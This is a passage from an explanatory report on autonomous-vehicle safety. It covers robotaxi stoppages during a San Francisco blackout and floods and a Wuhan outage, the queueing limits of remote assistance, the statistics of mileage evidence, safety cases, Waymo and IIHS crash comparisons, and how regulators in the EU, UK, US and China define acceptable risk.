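| 5.53 pm | A dispatcher trying to get that car moved is still on hold with Waymo |
| About 5.55 pm | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 6–8 pm | The city receives more reports of problem vehicles than at any other time that day |

Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Meanwhile, the dispatch centre was handling about 40% more emergency calls than usual. Stopped Waymo cars also blocked public transport vehicles in seven recorded incidents, delaying one by 41 minutes.

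Waymo reported 1,593 "stoppage events" among the 829 cars that had driven in the affected area, or about two per car. The commission defines a stoppage event as a stop of at least two minutes in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. A summary of a later hearing by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, mistakenly refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis.

Waymo objects that the count is a poor measure of its effect on traffic. It may include cars that were waiting in a jam, yielding to another vehicle or reacting to erratic drivers, and identifying these cases requires reviewing each stop by hand. In over 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. In the rest, at least 63 according to SFCTA, staff had to retrieve the car, though some of these cars were parked out of the way.

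The objection is reasonable, but the 96% figure is not very reassuring unless the length of each stop is known. A car that blocked a junction for half an hour and then drove on would count as resolved. Waymo has not published how long its cars obstructed traffic, and the city's records are incomplete and lack the locations of the stops. SFMTA identified 42 incidents involving automated vehicles that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday, but acknowledges that it is hard to separate their effects from those of the blackout. Waymo knew of two cases in which first responders had moved its cars, while the city had documented at least four.

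In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith questions whether a car that waits like this should count as Level 4, since a Level 4 car must handle its own fallback. He argues that Level 3 may be the more accurate label if the car simply pauses in a busy lane where a human driver would not.

Waymo has since introduced an internal alert that detects a sudden rise in requests about dark signals. Waymo can also mark an area as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context so they send fewer requests for help. At the hearing in March 2026, the company described more training for hotline staff and a system for handling urgent problems first. It declined to disclose the ratio of remote operators to cars or when it would have more capacity.

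### Why remote assistance saturates

Outsiders cannot calculate how close Waymo's operators are to their limit without that ratio, but a hypothetical fleet shows how quickly a queue can grow. Suppose 1,000 cars are driving during a blackout and each needs help after 6 minutes of driving. The company has 25 operators, who each take 1 minute per request, so together they clear 25 requests a minute, or 1,500 an hour.

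Once a queue has formed, the operators are always busy and 25 cars set off again every minute. At that rate they need 40 minutes to help all 1,000 cars once. Each car therefore gets help every 40 minutes, drives for 6 of them and stands still for the other 34:

*W* = *N*/*C* − *D* = 1,000/25 − 6 = 34 minutes

Here *N* is the number of cars, *C* the operators' capacity in requests per minute, and *D* the driving time between requests. *W* is the time from a car's request until it can drive again, including the minute the operator spends on it. At any moment, about 850 of the 1,000 cars are stopped.

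The formula applies only when there is a queue. The table shows what happens with the same staff as requests become more frequent, assuming they arrive evenly.

| Driving time between requests | Standing time per request | Cars standing at once |
|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 1 minute | 8 |
| 39 minutes | 1 minute | 25 |
| 20 minutes | 20 minutes | 500 |
| 6 minutes | 34 minutes | 850 |

Requests can become three times as frequent, from one per car every 120 minutes of driving to one every 39, before a queue forms. Until then, a manager who watched only the waiting times would see almost no warning. If the interval then fell suddenly to 6 minutes, all 1,000 cars would ask for help within the next 6 minutes, but the operators could answer only 150 of them, leaving the other 850 stopped in the queue.

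A real queue could be worse because cars block each other, as Smith noticed in images from San Francisco. If operators answer requests in order of arrival, they may clear a car that is still blocked by another robotaxi. They would do better to free the car at the front first, or the one in an ambulance's path, but then the software has to treat the cars as a group. Smith also suggests that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could add to the delays caused by the shortage of staff.

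### The Wuhan outage of March 2026

More operators would not help if the cars could not contact them, as reportedly happened in Wuhan, China. On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of the road and did not move. The AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on Baidu puts the number at 100 or more, some on elevated roads. iFeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) reports 80 to 100 stopped cars, some on two of the city's ring roads, and several rear-end crashes. Police reported no injuries.

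Some passengers got help much faster than others. One saw an on-screen promise of staff within five minutes, waited ten, then pressed the SOS button and reached an employee in seconds. The employee blamed a network fault, and the passenger opened the door and left (FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026)). Another said the system repeatedly cut off the emergency call and that reaching customer service by phone took more than 20 attempts (iFeng's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026)). A third spent nearly two hours on an elevated road until traffic police rescued them.

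The cause is only partly established. In a preliminary finding, police attributed the stops to a system failure. iFeng reported in July that the cars had lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a programmed stop on the spot. The article names no official source, but its account is consistent with the employee's remark about a network fault. The city's transport bureau announced an investigation on 2 April and said it would publish the results. According to FintecDaily, as of early September Baidu had not disclosed what had gone wrong or how it had fixed the problem.

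If the cloud explanation is right, the cars' response was the main weakness. A self-driving car should still be able to reach the roadside when its connection fails, as long as its sensors and steering work. Stopping immediately may also seem acceptable when engineers analyse one car, but be dangerous when 100 cars do it on the same evening.

Apollo Go suspended its service across the city on 1 April. Caixin, a Chinese news outlet cited in Huxiu's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026), reported that regulators told robotaxi companies to inspect their own systems and that several companies slowed their expansion. In July, San Vicente reported in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (2026) that China had restored its authorisation for robotaxis after suspending it for several months.

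A mandatory national standard, which reached its final draft in June, addresses the suspected cause. It would require the driving system to choose and carry out a reasonable response by itself when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. This would prohibit a design that relies on a remote operator to get the car out of danger.

Some people in Wuhan could book rides again in August, mainly in outlying districts. The restart seems to have been limited, because Huxiu reported in late November that Apollo Go was running road tests in one district to prepare for a phased return of commercial service.

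### The San Francisco floods of November 2026

On 18 November 2026, almost a year after the blackout, a storm flooded parts of San Francisco. At about 10.20 am, a Waymo car stopped in front of water spouting from manhole covers on Oak Street. Unlike the Waymo car that drove into a flood in San Antonio in April, it stayed out of the water, but it blocked one of the few lanes that other drivers could still use (Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*).

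Elsewhere in the city, a passenger named Edward Frazer posted that he had been in a Waymo car for an hour and a half, that it had pulled over more than ten times, and that he could no longer connect to customer support. He guessed that too many people were calling at once. Each stop may have been sensible, but together they left him stuck in a flooded city with nobody to ask for help.

Waymo paused the service at around 11 am. The company said it had tracked the storm in advance and already reduced its fleet, according to The Machine Record's incident registry entry *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service* (2026). The reduction was evidently insufficient, but without knowing its size, we cannot tell whether a larger one would have been enough.

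Waymo stopped service completely before the next storm. San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, announced that the company had agreed to pause ahead of heavy rain and unusually high tides (St. Clair (2026), in *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*). The pause began at 4 am on 23 November and had no end date (Barmann (2026), in *Monday Morning Headlines*).

### Which measures would help most?

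The invented fleet allows a rough comparison of ways to shorten the queue. Each row changes one thing and leaves the rest as before.

| Change | Standing time per request | Cars standing at once |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34 minutes | 850 of 1,000 |
| Cars need help half as often | 28 minutes | 700 of 1,000 |
| Twice as many operators | 14 minutes | 700 of 1,000 |
| Half as many cars | 14 minutes | 350 of 500 |
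| Cars need help a tenth as often | 1 minute | 16 of 1,000 |

Letting cars decide without confirmation could be the most effective change, but only if it removes nearly all the requests. It is also the only change in the table that would still work if the connection failed. The danger is that a car will cross when it should have waited. Suppose a car misjudges one dark junction in 10,000 by itself and one in 100,000 with a human's confirmation. Over 7,000 crossings, that would mean an average of 0.7 dangerous crossings instead of 0.07. Some extra risk may be justified if it keeps ambulances moving, but a company would need real error rates to decide, and Waymo has not published any.

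Withdrawing the service before a storm avoids both problems. People lose rides when they may badly want them, but human drivers and public transport can replace some of those. The larger limitation is that withdrawal requires a forecast. San Francisco's officials worry about earthquakes, which could cut power and communications without warning and start fires at the same time.

If the cars are already on the road, the company has to recall them, which creates more work for the operators. If each of the 1,000 cars needs help three more times on its way to the depot, the operators face 3,000 requests, which take two hours to clear. Staggering the recall does not reduce this total, but it lets most cars wait in parking spaces instead of at junctions. Waymo did this during the blackout, telling its cars to pull over and then returning them in waves. Suspending rides does not clear the streets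 immediately, as the many reports to the city between 6 and 8 pm show.

A limit on the number of cars in an area would keep the workload manageable from the start. The 25 operators could help 175 cars without a queue, even if each car needed help after every 6 minutes of driving. But a permanent limit of 175 would keep 825 of the 1,000 cars off the road on ordinary days. A limit that tightened when requests started to rise would keep far fewer cars off the road, but the company would have only minutes to apply it, and the surplus cars would need somewhere to park.

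San Francisco has asked the state for emergency plans that scale with the size of a company's fleet, joint exercises with city agencies, and data on where and for how long cars stop. Regulators can also restrict the types of road the cars may use. California barred Waymo from freeways from 11 November 2026, after its cars had again entered construction zones (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). This keeps stopped cars away from the fastest traffic but does not prevent them from blocking city streets.

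When a car blocks a fire engine, the quickest solution may be for a firefighter to move it. In San Francisco, firefighters first try hand signals, then talk to the company through the car's speaker and microphone. If the company's staff cannot move the car remotely, they may release control to the firefighter. During the blackout, this process could stall because it depended on the same overloaded company. A control that trained responders could unlock without calling anyone would avoid the queue, but it would need protection against theft and misuse. It should also remain a last resort. City officials and Waymo agreed at the March hearing that companies rely too much on first responders to remove disabled cars.

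Passengers need a way out that does not depend on the company. Waymo tells them to stay seated with their seatbelts fastened if the car cannot continue, but lets them get out if they think that is best. That works on a quiet street, but on an elevated ring road leaving the car could be more dangerous than staying in it, so passengers there need the police to close a lane and reach them. Doors should therefore open without a network connection, and an emergency button should connect passengers directly to the police if the company's system is down.

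## What evidence shows that the remaining risk is acceptable?

Some risk remains however good a vehicle's sensors and fallbacks are, and somebody has to decide whether the public should accept it. The strongest evidence comes from ordinary driving, where Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers on the roads where the company operates. But crash rates provide little evidence about safety in dense fog, and they leave out most of the harm that a stopped car causes when nobody hits it. Developers fill some of these gaps with tests, then combine all the evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

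### Why driving alone cannot settle it

Suppose a fleet completes *n* trials without a failure, and each trial has the same unknown probability *p* of failing. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

To show that its cars have fewer than one serious crash per 100 million km in dense fog, a company would need about 300 million km of driving in such fog without a serious crash. If fog makes up 0.1% of their driving, the cars would have to drive about 300 billion km in total. A fleet of 10,000 cars, each covering 100,000 km a year, would take about 300 years to drive that far. A single serious crash in fog would raise the distance needed in fog to about 474 million km.

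By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles (437 million km) without a human driver. If 0.1% of that distance was in dense fog and no serious crash happened there, the upper bound on the serious crash rate in fog would be about 690 per 100 million km. Human drivers in the same areas have about 13 serious crashes per 100 million km in all weather. So even with no serious crashes in fog, Waymo's true rate there could be about 50 times the human average.

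The same formula applies to fallbacks. To show that a fallback succeeds 99.9% of the time, engineers need about 3,000 activations without a failure. They can run these on a test track, but they would learn little about stopping on a wet bend from 3,000 stops on one dry, straight road.

The formula also applies only if the car does not change. In *Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures*, Popov, Buerkle and colleagues (2022) consider mileage evidence impractical for large fleets with frequent software updates. Strictly speaking, each new version must accumulate its mileage from zero. Engineers can carry over older evidence only if they can argue that the update does not affect the behaviour in question.

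Popov and colleagues propose breaking the problem into parts. An accident usually requires both a dangerous situation and a failure to deal with it. In their model, a car can be in normal driving, in a hazard it has noticed, in one it has overlooked, in one it has noticed late, or in a false alarm. Any of the hazardous states can lead to an accident. A much simplified version is

accident rate = hazards per hour × P(overlooked) × P(accident if overlooked)

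The target is at most one severe accident per 100,000 hours, which would take 300,000 hours without an accident to demonstrate. If a car meets one hazard per hour and one in ten overlooked hazards ends in an accident, it can meet the target by overlooking at most one hazard in 10,000. Engineers can check this by testing the car on about 30,000 hazards, many of which they can stage.

The saving depends on knowing the other two numbers. Popov and colleagues estimated from drone recordings of German motorways that hazards last about four seconds on average. They included only cars travelling at 100 to 130 km/h and no pedestrians, so their figures do not apply to a foggy city street.

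### What tests can and cannot show

| Method | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario tests | Whether the car handles chosen situations | How it handles situations nobody chose |
| Simulation | Results for millions of variations, including crashes | Effects that the simulator leaves out or gets wrong |
| Fault injection | How the car responds when engineers disconnect a camera or delay a message | How often such faults occur, or what happens when no part is faulty |
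| Fog chamber | What the sensors detect through real droplets at a measured visibility | How the car drives at speed or in patchy fog |
| Closed-track test of the stop | How the real car brakes and steers, and where it ends up | Whether it would have noticed the fog, and how other drivers would react |

Scenario tests can expose a poor system quickly. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on the University of Michigan's test track. The system showed 6 of the 14 driving skills they looked for and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. The tests also revealed previously unknown dangerous scenarios. Showing that a much better system is safe would take far more testing, because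 such a system would rarely fail.

Engineers can shorten this work by simulating dangerous events more often than they really occur and correcting for the difference afterwards. Suppose a pedestrian steps in front of a car once in 10,000 real trips, but on every simulated trip. If the car hits her in 2 of 1,000 simulations, the estimate for real traffic is 0.002 / 10,000, or 2 collisions in 10 million trips. If pedestrians actually step out once in 1,000 trips, the estimate is ten times too low.

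To validate a simulator, engineers run the same test in the simulator and on a track, then check whether the simulator predicts the result of a test they did not use to tune it. They have to do this separately for each effect, because a simulator may predict braking distance to within a metre and still get fog wrong. In the Beijing recordings of Wang and colleagues, simulated fog was three to four times too easy for the camera model. Draft guidance for the UN rules, listed on the vehicle-regulation website GlobalAutoRegs, includes a framework for judging a simulation's credibility.

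Fault injection can miss hazards that arise without a component failure. Exponent found no hardware or software failure in the Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, so disconnecting its parts one by one would probably not have revealed the problem. Fog chambers are limited by their size. A 30-metre chamber cannot be used to test whether a vehicle detects a pedestrian 40 metres away.

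On a track, engineers can vary the speed, the bend, the grip and the moment at which a sensor fails. Five values of each give 625 combinations, so 3,000 stops would average fewer than five per combination. Because engineers usually trigger these stops with a command or by covering a sensor, the tests are good evidence that the car can stop, but not that it will start a stop on its own when one is needed.

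### A safety case for stopping in fog

A safety case starts with a claim, for example that "the vehicle reaches an acceptable stop when fog exceeds its limits". The company first has to define "acceptable", or any stop would satisfy the claim. It might require the car to leave the traffic lanes wherever there is a free shoulder, and to keep its collision risk below a stated level until somebody removes the car. The company then splits the claim into smaller ones.

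| Smaller claim | Possible evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The visibility limit is low-risk for the car's speed | Chamber tests of detection range, braking tests | People in dark clothing disappear sooner than test dummies |
| The monitor detects in time that fog exceeds the limit | Drives in real fog with a separate visibility meter | Few fogs, and sudden fog banks |
| The car chooses an acceptable place | Simulation, maps, recorded drives | The place may be occupied, or a fire station entrance |
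| The car carries out the stop | Track tests, fault injection | Ice, or water on several sensors at once |
| The stopped car poses no unreasonable risk | Traffic data, times taken to clear stopped cars | Drivers behind cannot see it in the fog either |

The monitor is probably the weakest part of the claim. Suppose the company completes 3,000 track stops without a failure and drives into 60 separate fogs, all of which the monitor detects. The upper bound on the failure rate is then 0.1% for the stop but 5% for the monitor. The company therefore cannot support a success rate above about 95% for the whole claim, and another 3,000 track stops would not change this. It needs to test the monitor in more separate fogs. Sixty readings from one foggy morning would not be enough, because they are not independent.

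NHTSA is investigating Tesla crashes in which the monitor warned too late or not at all, which is a reason to take this doubt seriously.

UL 4600, an American standard for driverless vehicles first published in 2020, describes what such a safety case should cover. Koopman, who analysed the Cruise crash, led work on the first draft. The standard lists many hazards and common mistakes that a company must address, but it sets no maximum crash rate. It also calls for safety performance indicators, measurements that test the safety case's assumptions on the road. If the safety case assumes that the monitor fails to detect fog once in 1,000 times, and it fails three times in the first 100, the safety case no longer holds, even if nobody was hurt.

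Researchers at the University of York have published two methods for building these arguments. AMLAS (2021) covers a single machine-learning component, such as the monitor, from safety requirements through data and training to testing and deployment. Each stage has to produce evidence for the safety case. SACE (2022) covers the whole system, and the fog claim belongs in its stage on operation outside the intended conditions.

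These methods make gaps easier to find but do not fill them. Companies also usually write their own safety cases and have an interest in a favourable conclusion. An independent assessor can help by looking for evidence against the company's claim, such as a case where the monitor gave no warning in fog.

### How often do driverless fleets crash?

The largest published comparison is Waymo's own, which covers driverless trips in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, the San Francisco Bay Area and Atlanta up to June 2026.

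| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The first row implies about 3 serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo counted its own crashes from the reports NHTSA requires, and human crashes from police records for the same counties, excluding freeways. It gave more weight to the areas where its cars drive most and raised the human rate for injury crashes to allow for the 32% not reported to police. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), published in a peer-reviewed journal, describes an earlier version of the method. Waymo also publishes the data, so outsiders can repeat the calculation.

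Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) provide a more independent check in *Rise of the machines*. They work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund. They read reports of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes that met this standard in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers (95% confidence interval: 60% to 75%). The judgments were subjective, but the researchers counted doubtful cases against the driverless cars.

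The two studies differ most in Austin, where the IIHS study had little data, but the gap is also wide in San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's crash rate there was only 35% lower than that of human drivers, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. The results differ partly because the studies count different crashes and use different human benchmarks. Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 1.27 in the IIHS study. Adjusting the IIHS figure for unreported crashes raises it only to about 1.9.

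Most of the remaining gap probably comes from location, since the IIHS study covers the whole urban area and Waymo gives more weight to the busy streets its cars use. Waymo's approach is reasonable, but the result depends heavily on this weighting. Against a benchmark of 1.9, Waymo's injury rate would be about 65% lower rather than 90% lower.

Empty cars also lower the injury count. Waymo's cars drive nearly half of their California miles without a passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared the share of crashes that injure somebody in driverless and human-driven vehicles, and found that empty cars accounted for about 42% of the difference. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy even when its cars are empty, and that crashes that deploy an airbag have fallen by about as much as injury crashes.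 Empty cars therefore cannot explain most of the reduction in injury crashes.

Neither study shows whether Waymo's vehicles have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal Waymo crashes in the 50 million miles they studied, but at the human crash rate in their data, only about 1.1 would be expected over that distance. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have a one-in-three chance of recording none. Waymo states that it still has too few miles to compare fatal crashes separately.

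The results also apply only to Waymo. Other companies do not publish their driverless mileage, so their crash rates cannot be calculated (IIHS, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026).

### Do the crash rates cover bad weather and stopped cars?

The evidence covers bad weather only in part. Waymo's figures include any rain and fog its cars drove through, but the company does not report results for those conditions separately, and none of the cities has much snow. In the IIHS study, 2 of the 64 crashes happened on wet roads, a share similar to that for human drivers. But nobody has published how many miles the cars drove on wet roads, so there is no crash rate for those conditions.

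Waymo also withdraws its cars before some storms. This safety measure prevents crashes, but it also means that a low crash rate partly reflects the company's decisions about when to drive. The rate doesn't measure how the cars would cope if a forecast were wrong. Quartz (2026) reports a similar criticism from analysts, who point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

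Waymo's crash rates include a stopped robotaxi only if something hits it. If a driver swerves around one and hits a cyclist, Waymo does not count the crash. It excludes such crashes because police data also count only vehicles that make contact. This makes the comparison with human drivers fair, but it leaves out a kind of harm that matters more for driverless cars. The rates also leave out delays, such as that of the ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late during the San Francisco blackout.

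Crashes from behind are the most relevant ones in the data. Waymo reports 48% fewer front-to-rear crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, compared with 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions. Front-to-rear crashes make up about half of its remaining injury crashes. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles ran into Waymo's cars from behind 40% less often, but that estimate is uncertain enough that there may be no difference.

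Jang compared how often driverless and human-driven vehicles were stationary at the moment of impact. In sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, 65% of driverless vehicles were stationary, compared with 6% of human-driven ones. In crashes where one vehicle turned into another's path, the figures were 42% and 5%. But in rear-end crashes, driverless vehicles were stationary less often than human-driven ones, 52% compared with 65%.

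Unusual stops could explain the first two results, but so could cautious driving, where the car stops before someone else hits it. The crash reports do not reliably distinguish a fallback stop from a wait at a red light. Jang also used a language model to classify the crashes, and the model's crash types matched the official data fields only 74% of the time.

To measure the harm from stopping, companies would have to report more than crashes, such as the minutes their cars spend blocking a lane and the delays they cause to emergency vehicles, both per million miles. San Francisco has already asked for some of this data.

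### How safe is safe enough?

Suppose average human drivers have 20 serious crashes per billion km, careful drivers have 10, and a driverless fleet has 12. The fleet is acceptable if the criterion is to be safer than an average driver, but not if it is to be at least as safe as a careful one.

| Criterion | What it requires | Result for this fleet |
|---|---|---|
| No worse than a careful human | A rate of 10 or less | Fails |
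| Positive risk balance | Less harm overall than the human driving it replaces | Passes |
| As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) | Every further safety measure whose cost is not grossly out of proportion to its benefit | Depends on which measures are left |

A strong argument for accepting a positive risk balance is that waiting for a better system would leave more people injured in the meantime. But a good overall result, like a model's average score, can hide a serious danger in fog. If the fleet had 300 serious crashes per billion km in dense fog, and dense fog made up 0.1% of its driving, its average would rise only from 12 to 12.3 and it would still pass easily. The calculation also has to include harm from blocked roads.

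Comparison with a careful human can avoid this problem if regulators apply it to each situation. A careful driver in thick fog slows down and may pull off the road, so a driverless car should do no worse. This benchmark is hard to establish because police records include drunk, tired and distracted drivers, and nobody records how many miles careful people drive in fog. Developers therefore have to use a model of a careful driver, and the result depends on the reaction time they assume.

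Under ALARP, a principle of British safety law, a company must consider what else it could do to reduce risk. Suppose a heated radar cover costs £200 per car and prevents one serious crash for every 5,000 cars, or £1 million per crash prevented. If preventing that crash is worth £500,000, the cost is twice the benefit. A regulator might well require the cover anyway, because in British practice a company may refuse a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. A company must therefore keep looking for improvements even when its fleet is already safer than human drivers, but ALARP does not give engineers a number to test against.

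Teoh and colleagues warn that a driverless fleet is not "safe" just because it has a lower crash rate than human drivers. Waymo agrees that its crash comparison does not establish what is safe enough, and relies on its safety case to do so.

### What regulators require in December 2026

The UN rules require a driving system to pose no unreasonable risk and to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. Manufacturers choose how to show this. Proposed guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would let them use data on human drivers, a model driver or rules of good behaviour, without giving any of them preference. Two companies could therefore meet the same requirement with different thresholds.

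The rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring after release than on tests with fixed pass marks (GlobalAutoRegs). This suits a problem like fog, which no single test can cover, but authorities must be skilled enough to find weak arguments in a safety case. The motoring federation FIA, in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), calls the rules a beginning and not "the definitive validation of this technology".

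The UN forum adopted two texts with different legal effects on 24 June 2026. UN Regulation No. 185 lets participating countries recognise each other's approvals, but it is not yet in force. In a notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave those countries six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do. The other text, a global technical regulation, takes effect in a country only when that country writes it into its own law. The United States and China take part in the system for global technical regulations but not in the one for mutual recognition.

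| Place | Approval before driverless use | Safety criterion |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Approval of the vehicle type, plus permission to operate in an area | No unreasonable risk |
| UK | Authorisation under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, not yet fully in force | At least as safe as careful and competent human drivers |
| US | No general federal approval of driving software; some states require permits | No federal crash-rate threshold; NHTSA can seek a recall for an unreasonable safety risk |
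| China | Local permits and a national pilot programme | National safety standard in final draft since June |

The EU came closest to setting a number for acceptable risk. As adopted, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) suggests an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation, though manufacturers may use another measure. By the rule of three, a company would need 30 million hours without a death to show through driving alone that it meets this limit. At an average of 30 km/h, that is 900 million km, about twice the distance Waymo has driven.

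The British government has allowed for pilot services before the full system starts, which it planned for the second half of 2027. The United States relies mainly on manufacturers to certify their own vehicles and on NHTSA to act when a defect appears. That may change, since in October 2026 NHTSA (2026) sent the UN working group a list of possible chapters on automated driving, including safety cases, remote assistance and dealings with emergency responders.

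Robots in the EU fall under the Machinery Directive until 20 January 2027, when the new Machinery Regulation starts to apply. The regulation requires an outside body to assess machines in which self-evolving, machine-learning software performs a safety function. It is less clear whether this covers a neural network that stops learning before the robot is sold. Autonomous mobile machines will also need a function that lets a supervisor stop them remotely.

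Much less operating experience is available for walking robots than for robotaxis. Agility reports 65,000 hours for its Digit robots, all behind barriers. Even if nobody was injured in that time, the upper bound on the injury rate is one per 22,000 hours. At that rate, a fleet of 500 robots working 20 hours a day would injure almost 170 people a year.
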